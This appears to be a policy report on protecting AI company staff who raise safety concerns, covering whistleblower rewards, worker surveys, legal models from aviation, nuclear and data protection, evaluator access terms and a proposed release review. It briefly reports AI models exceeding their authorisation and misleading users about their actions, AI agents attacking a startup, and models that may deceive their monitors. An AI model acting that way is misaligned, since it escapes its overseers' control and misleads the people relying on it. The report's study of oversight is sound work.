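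The study shows a correlation, and managers who listen to staff may also run the company better in other ways that could reduce lawsuits on their own. Fewer lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of public safety. IZA World of Labor, a research publisher, lists fewer outside reports and avoided fines for companies as an advantage of internal reporting. That is good for the public if the company fixes the problem, but a company can also avoid an outside report by persuading an evaluator to drop her objection to a dangerous model.

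### Rewards and false reports

Rewards can offset some of an informant's losses, but critics worry that they attract weak or invented claims. Under the False Claims Act, someone who successfully sues a company for defrauding the US government receives part of the recovered money. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds against the government with other corporate frauds and found that rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous suits.

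Beri and Baker found a financial motive in 27% of their cases, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid a reward. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and a third or more also held a grudge. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether money weakens the moral motive.

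Rewards can bring in more tips than an agency can handle. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. The awards may be for tips from earlier years, so a success rate can't be calculated from these figures. Critics say only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, which would mean at least 500 each per year. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as the regulator rarely acts on them. If it often fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the rules.

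SB 53 has no reward scheme, and its fines are too small to fund generous rewards. The maximum fine is $1 million, so even an award of 30%, the top of the SEC's range, would be $300,000, a little over half of the median annual pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for an Anthropic engineer. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI informants a higher share than the SEC does unless the fines are very large. But the reward must stay below the fine, or an informant and a company could break the law together and split the profit.

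### What AI workers have said

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey by the Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity.

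The 82% figure is weaker evidence about safety than the headline suggests, because the question also covered accuracy and capability. The figure would therefore include someone who said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration. People who regret keeping quiet are also more likely to answer such a survey. The reasons respondents gave are more useful than the total, because they match the pressures that former OpenAI and Anthropic staff have described.

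A 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, found that three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful AI behaviour, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. The report warned that staff might fear looking resistant to innovation. These workers only use AI tools, so their position is closer to that of a nurse or claims reviewer than to that of an evaluator at a frontier developer.

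The most relevant survey appears to have no published results as of early December 2026. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It asks what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer.

Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI cannot check respondents' identities. Instead, it recruits through known entry points, asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. These checks may exclude impostors, but they cannot correct for who chooses to take part. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protection, which might put off staff who are content with their company's system. AIWI says it will not compare companies, so the results may not show whether staff at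 one developer are more afraid than staff at another.

AIWI's conversations with insiders in 2025 gave some idea of what the survey might find. Many did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One expected subtle consequences for making a report rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. This suggests that publishing the policy would help, because staff could read it without alerting anyone. AIWI did not say how many people it spoke to.

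On-camera interviews have the opposite problem, because only people willing to be identified take part. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania described the interviews in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

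Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative, since it used its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented. But the interviews show that some employees can discuss extinction in public under their own names. Discussing a general danger is less risky than revealing that a specific model failed a test, so the interviews are weak evidence of how a company would treat a specific report.

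### Whether AI workers' warnings have changed anything

Speaking up has sometimes worked. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024 after former staff spoke to a journalist, and it shelved erotic content in ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected. Other warnings failed, reportedly including those two OpenAI employees gave about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

People reacted unusually quickly to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

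It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed researchers in July, and many executives had warned about AI for years. Being willing to slow down is also different from slowing down, particularly when the offer depends on rivals slowing down too. Both companies were planning stock market listings, and they feared that an agreement to pause might break competition law.

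Successful internal warnings are the hardest to count. If an evaluator persuades her manager to delay a release by two weeks, neither has any reason to tell a reporter. The public record therefore overrepresents warnings that companies ignored. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests anonymous staff surveys to counter self-censorship. A developer could also use these surveys to ask whether a concern had changed a decision.

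### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings about costs probably apply in part to AI staff. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowing to be expensive for them because many give up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. But experienced AI researchers are scarce, and other organisations often want to hire them. After xAI dismissed Devin Kim, he became president of the Center for AI Safety. A lesser-known engineer might struggle more, especially if future employers saw her as a leaker.

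Higher unemployment benefits encouraged workers to complain about unsafe workplaces, but they would replace only a tiny part of a frontier engineer's pay. A closer equivalent would be a court order that keeps her shares vesting until her case ends. No study appears to have tested whether such orders make AI staff more willing to report.

The evidence about useful reports applies best when an AI worker reports something that has already happened. For example, if a worker reports that a developer promised to test a model for biological risk but released it without the test, a regulator can usually find out whether the report is right by asking for the test records, much as a fraud investigator asks for the accounts.

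Forecasts are harder to judge. If 100 evaluators each correctly warned that a different model had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, five of the models would cause one on average. A company could call the other 95 warnings false alarms, although every warning was accurate. An evaluator who exaggerated a 0.1% risk as 5% would also almost never be found out. Telling careful forecasters from careless ones would require many similar warnings and a record of how each turned out.

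Most of the fraud research starts from frauds that came to light, so it shows how employees helped expose known cases but not how often their suspicions were correct. A reward scheme would also be hard to apply to forecasts, because the regulator would have to decide whether to pay someone who warned of a disaster that never happened.

Outside checks matter for the same reason. OSHA can send an inspector to look at an unguarded machine, but judging whether a model can deceive its monitors may take weeks of testing and access that only the developer can grant. In the workplace study, a rise in reports led to more violations being found, but that would not necessarily happen where outsiders cannot check the reports.

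AI companies also work faster than most of the organisations in the case studies. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years, so a report after several months could still stop much of the harm. An AI evaluator may have days to report a problem before a release, and if someone then publishes or steals the model's weights, the company cannot recall them.

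## What does an employer owe the staff who make safety decisions?

Workers often report to a regulator late and can lose their jobs for it, so what the employer does beforehand matters a lot. Some of an employer's responsibilities are legal duties, which a court or regulator can enforce. Others are voluntary commitments, which the company can usually change, or recommended practices, which nobody has promised to follow. Staff who make safety decisions about AI can rely on few legal duties, and the clearest one protects people who use AI systems, not those who test new models.

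### The duty to give overseers real authority

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, reverse its output and stop it.

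The duty on employers isn't in force yet because it is among the rules for high-risk AI that the EU has postponed to December 2027 or August 2028. After that, an organisation that breaks it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Formal authority to overrule an AI system is of little use without time to check its output. Suppose a city uses AI to flag benefit claims as probable fraud, and a caseworker has to confirm or reject 400 flags in a 37-hour week, or about five and a half minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, she can check 111 of them and has to guess at the other 289. No court appears to have decided how much time counts as the necessary support. A target that punishes overrides, like naviHealth's, would be a clearer breach, because someone who loses pay for overruling a system doesn't really have authority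 over it.

Article 26 does not itself ban retaliation. Once it applies, a caseworker who reports that she lacks time or authority will be reporting a breach of the AI Act, and EU whistleblower law should protect her. If she loses her job for overruling the software without reporting a breach, she must rely on ordinary dismissal law.

Evaluators at a frontier developer fall outside Article 26 because they test a model before anyone uses it. Their nearest European equivalent is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about risk and giving risk assessors enough independence. Signing is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, so a company that ignored the promise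 might have to explain itself to the EU's AI Office.

### Engineers who certify aircraft

American aviation law goes further by making pressure itself an offence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own engineers do some certification work on its behalf, so some Boeing employees decide whether Boeing aircraft meet federal standards. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress added the offence in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

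Under the text on FindLaw, a supervisor at a company that makes transport category airplanes, mainly airliners and large cargo aircraft, may not interfere with this work and personally faces a civil penalty for each violation. Interference includes "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the engineer improperly. It also includes giving the engineer other duties that conflict with certification. Engineers must promptly report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and send the results to the FAA.

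In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for alleged violations. The agency said that in one of them a Boeing employee had pressured a certification engineer to sign off a 737 MAX that the engineer had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

A similar law for AI would help an evaluator before she lost anything. If her manager threatened to remove her from the team unless she changed a result, the threat would be illegal even if he never carried it out, and she wouldn't have to prove why the company later dismissed her. The rule on conflicting duties would also cover an evaluator whose employer makes her responsible for meeting the launch date.

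But the aviation engineers apply published federal standards on a regulator's behalf. AI evaluators mostly apply thresholds their own company chose, so a manager who says a test is badly designed may be making a fair scientific point. The law also doesn't address quieter pressure, such as the Wisk director's alleged remark to Briahna O'Neill that the company couldn't wait two more weeks, and it wouldn't have covered her anyway because Wisk doesn't make airliners.

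### Nuclear workers and the safety-conscious workplace

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a binding rule against retaliation and a non-binding policy on workplace culture. The rule forbids nuclear operators and their contractors from punishing staff who raise safety concerns with the employer or the NRC. It also protects a worker who refuses to do something illegal, if she has told the employer why. The NRC can fine an operator that breaks the rule or suspend its licence, and the worker can seek her job back through the Labor Department. A parallel federal rule requires operators to post a notice of these rights where employees will pass it. Under the same rule, an operator can still discipline someone who has raised a concern if it has a legitimate reason.

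In 1996 the NRC said it expected employers to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which people feel free to raise concerns with managers and the regulator. It also expected employees who go to the regulator to normally tell their employer first or at the same time. Separate programmes for raising concerns are helpful but not compulsory (Federal Register, 1996). When a contractor retaliates, the NRC considers how well the operator supervised the contractor and whether the operator tried to resolve the matter.

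Later NRC guidance describes such an environment as expected "although not required by regulation". In March 2003 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to work towards a binding rule and asked for guidance on best practice instead, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. In 2002, six years after the NRC set out its expectation, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin liner. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), ignoring or punishing workers led to severe safety problems at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The NRC can still impose stricter terms on a single plant, and in 1996 it ordered Millstone's owner to bring in outsiders to oversee how it handled employees' concerns.

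The NRC's approach to contractors would suit AI well, because developers rely on freelance testers and outside firms. But no AI regulator has the NRC's leverage. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, and the agency keeps its own inspectors on site. An AI developer needs no licence, and California's penalty for retaliation is $10,000. Evaluators embedded in a company could notice that staff are frightened, but they need the company's permission to be there. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments OpenAI agreed to in November checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

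### Data protection officers

EU data protection law protects the job of one employee, the data protection officer. Public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, must appoint one. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the employer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports to the highest level of management, and her other duties must not create a conflict of interest. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk and audit.

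A ban on instructions may be the most useful part for AI evaluators, because a manager could still overrule a finding but could not dictate it. The conflict rule would be uncomfortable for Anthropic if the officer responsible for its safety policy still judges complaints that the policy was breached.

A data protection officer, however, is one named person with legally defined tasks, while dozens of people may contribute to a finding about a model. Giving all of them special protection from dismissal would be a heavy burden, so a workable version would probably cover a few named reviewers. The officer can only advise, and an employer can still claim it dismissed her for another reason. German law reduces that problem by requiring a serious cause for any dismissal, even if the reason is unrelated to her data protection work. In 2022 the EU's highest court accepted this rule, provided that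 a company can still remove an officer who is unfit for the role.

### What AI companies have set up

OpenAI's safety cases and its safety reviews before staff use and before release are mostly voluntary. The company acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow releases. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, but its post doesn't specify when either must be involved.

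OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. When OpenAI later restructured, it made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over the restructuring, argues that the commitments cover the decisions staff made around the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training. If so, the nonprofit that controls those decisions has to answer for them to the state as well as to its own staff.

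In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, attributed the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing. This is good evidence that staff findings can stop a launch. But a model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and evaluators would face more pressure over one that customers loved.

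Anthropic has a route for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that the route also seems open to research partners and evaluation organisations, which is unusual. The route covers only what the company has promised in the policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, includes a procedure for outside review of risk reports (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even if the policy doesn't require it, so an employee who thinks the company should have used that freedom has no breach to report.

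Large developers can make such promises enforceable by putting them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires them to follow. An employee who reported a skipped release review would then be reporting a breach of state law. The same promise in a blog post would not usually have this effect.

### Rules for talking to evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The final terms leave METR fairly free, according to a later Reuters report carried by NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). The terms that OpenAI gave Apollo Research in November are stricter.

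| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not approved in advance |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
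| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute narrow redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Use of what staff say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Staff may treat METR's team much like colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

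Under OpenAI's rule on staff conversations, if an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days, Apollo can publish this only if it finds proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI confirms it. This protects the company from rumours and keeps an engineer who misremembered from starting one. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody talked, and if only three approved people knew about the monitor, it can narrow the source to them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this risk.

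OpenAI's terms also differ from one evaluator to another. Transluce may talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

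A written list of subjects employees may not discuss lets an employee check before she speaks, and lets a company that dismisses her point to the item she disclosed. The dispute over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals is hard to judge partly because nobody outside the company has seen a rule that covered the researchers' contact with METR.

A good confidentiality rule would list the approved channels as well as the forbidden subjects, and name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day. It would require a record of conversations that both the employee and the company can use later, and explain what happens after an honest mistake. The company should put permission to use the approved channels in the employee's own confidentiality agreement, because a contract between Anthropic and METR doesn't give an Anthropic engineer any rights she can easily enforce.

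Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners are public officials, and the bank does not choose them. US law also protects bank employees who report suspected violations to the banking regulators, but no equivalent law protects an engineer who confides in METR.

### Care for the person

When an automated system fails, the last person who could have stopped it often takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging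 Uber. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

California employers must generally cover the losses and legal costs that employees incur by doing their jobs, unless the employee knew that she was acting unlawfully. EU aviation law requires airlines to adopt a "just culture", in which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience but remain responsible for gross negligence and wilful violations. No AI law appears to require a just culture, but an AI company could adopt one and record how much time and information an evaluator had when she signed off on a model. If the model later caused harm, the record would show whether she had missed something obvious or had been given too little time.

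Evaluators may also have to read descriptions of child abuse, suicide or mass killing to find out what a model will produce. The best evidence that such material harms workers comes from content moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who said the work had traumatised them, though it denied wrongdoing. It also agreed to give them tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. EU employers have a general legal duty to protect workers' health, including their mental health. The main US federal duty covers hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so it protects these workers less.

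An employer can limit the hours staff spend on such material and let them leave the work without damaging their careers. Counselling should be independent of managers. Otherwise a company in a dispute with an evaluator could use her request for help to portray her as unstable. Confidentiality agreements should expressly allow staff to talk to doctors and therapists, since evaluators may be unsure whether they can describe their work to them.

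Since July 2024, most California employers have had to maintain a written plan against workplace violence, train staff and log incidents, including threats from outsiders. Threats to staff at home need further measures. A company can name teams instead of individuals in its public safety reports and pay to have employees' addresses removed from data brokers' sites. It should also promise that an employee who reports blackmail will not lose her job over the secret being used against her, unless that secret is a serious offence. While it investigates, it could suspend her access but keep her on full pay, so that the blackmailer gains nothing and she has little reason to give in.

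### A release review built to withstand pressure

The following review is a recommended practice, and no company is known to use all of it. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on a Monday. Before testing, it decided that the model would need stronger safeguards if more than 10 of 50 novices could use it to produce a workable plan for a biological attack. In the test, 19 succeed. The head of product thinks the novices were unusually skilled and asks the evaluator to describe the result as "within the expected range".

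1. Written findings. The evaluator files the result beside the threshold in a system that keeps every version. The head of product can add a comment but can't edit her text, and the request to reword it stays on file.
2. Two signatures. The release needs the approval of two reviewers, and neither one's pay or promotion depends on the product division.
3. Recorded dissent. Anyone who worked on the test can attach a dissent, and the reviewers must answer it in writing.
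4. A route to the board. If a reviewer refuses to sign or a dissenter rejects the answer, the file goes automatically to the board's safety committee, and the launch waits for its decision.
5. Investigators outside the manager's line. For a year after a refusal or dissent, the company may discipline that person only after someone who reports to the committee has examined the reasons and compared them with similar cases.

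The second signature helps only if the reviewers are independent. If each gives in to pressure one time in five, independently of the other, both will give in one time in 25. If the same executive decides both reviewers' bonuses, they will tend to give in together, and the chance that both do is closer to one in five. The AI Act already has a similar safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

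In the example, one reviewer signs and the other refuses. The committee receives the file on Friday and learns that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. If only a fifth of novices could really succeed, 19 or more out of 50 would do so in about one test in 400. The sample could still be biased, so the committee delays the release for two weeks and orders a second test with novices whose training has been checked. This time eight succeed. Because the results differ, the committee has the evaluators compare the two groups, and they find that 14 of the first 50 had studied biology at university. The company releases the model with the original safeguards.

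The evaluator's result was misleading, but she did her job properly, and the company should treat her as it would if the second test had confirmed her result. Otherwise the next evaluator will wait to report a problem until she is certain, which may be after the launch. The head of product was right about the novices but wrong to ask for different wording, and the committee should tell him so.

Six months later the company investigates a leak and finds that the evaluator used an unapproved messaging app. Her manager wants to dismiss her. The investigator finds that four colleagues did the same and received warnings, so she gets a warning too. If she had sent the model's design to a rival, her dissent would not protect her from dismissal.

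### Delay, cost and abuse

A two-week delay is expensive when models improve every few weeks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor. If the invented company releases eight models a year and the committee delays two of them for two weeks each, the delays add up to four weeks, and a rival with no such review may gain customers. Companies already accept some delays of this kind. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, and Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

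Delay can sometimes be dangerous, for example when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are using. The review therefore needs an emergency route that requires only one signature, immediate notice to the committee and a full review within a week. The committee should count how often the company uses this route, because a company under pressure will be tempted to call ordinary launches emergencies.

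The direct cost is small for a frontier developer, which already employs reviewers and lawyers, but a start-up with 15 employees may have nobody outside the product team. The NRC's guidance says some protective practices aren't practical for every operator, depending on its size and hazards. A small AI company could pay an outside reviewer for the second signature, although qualified people are scarce and many already work for its competitors.

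Staff could abuse the procedure too, as they could whistleblower laws, by filing a dissent when they expect to be dismissed for poor work. They gain less if the procedure requires an outside examination of the reasons for a dismissal rather than banning dismissal. A reviewer might also block every model, perhaps because nobody blames reviewers for launches that never happen. The committee can overrule her. It should also require new evidence before anyone reopens a decision. Dissents may contain dangerous details or trade secrets, so only named people should read them.

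Managers can defeat the review in subtler ways, by choosing agreeable reviewers or giving them too much to read. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and they would be harder to influence if the board appointed them for three years. But directors may also want the launch, especially if they hold shares. The remaining checks are an evaluator who is free to publish and, where the procedure is part of a published SB 53 framework, the state of California.
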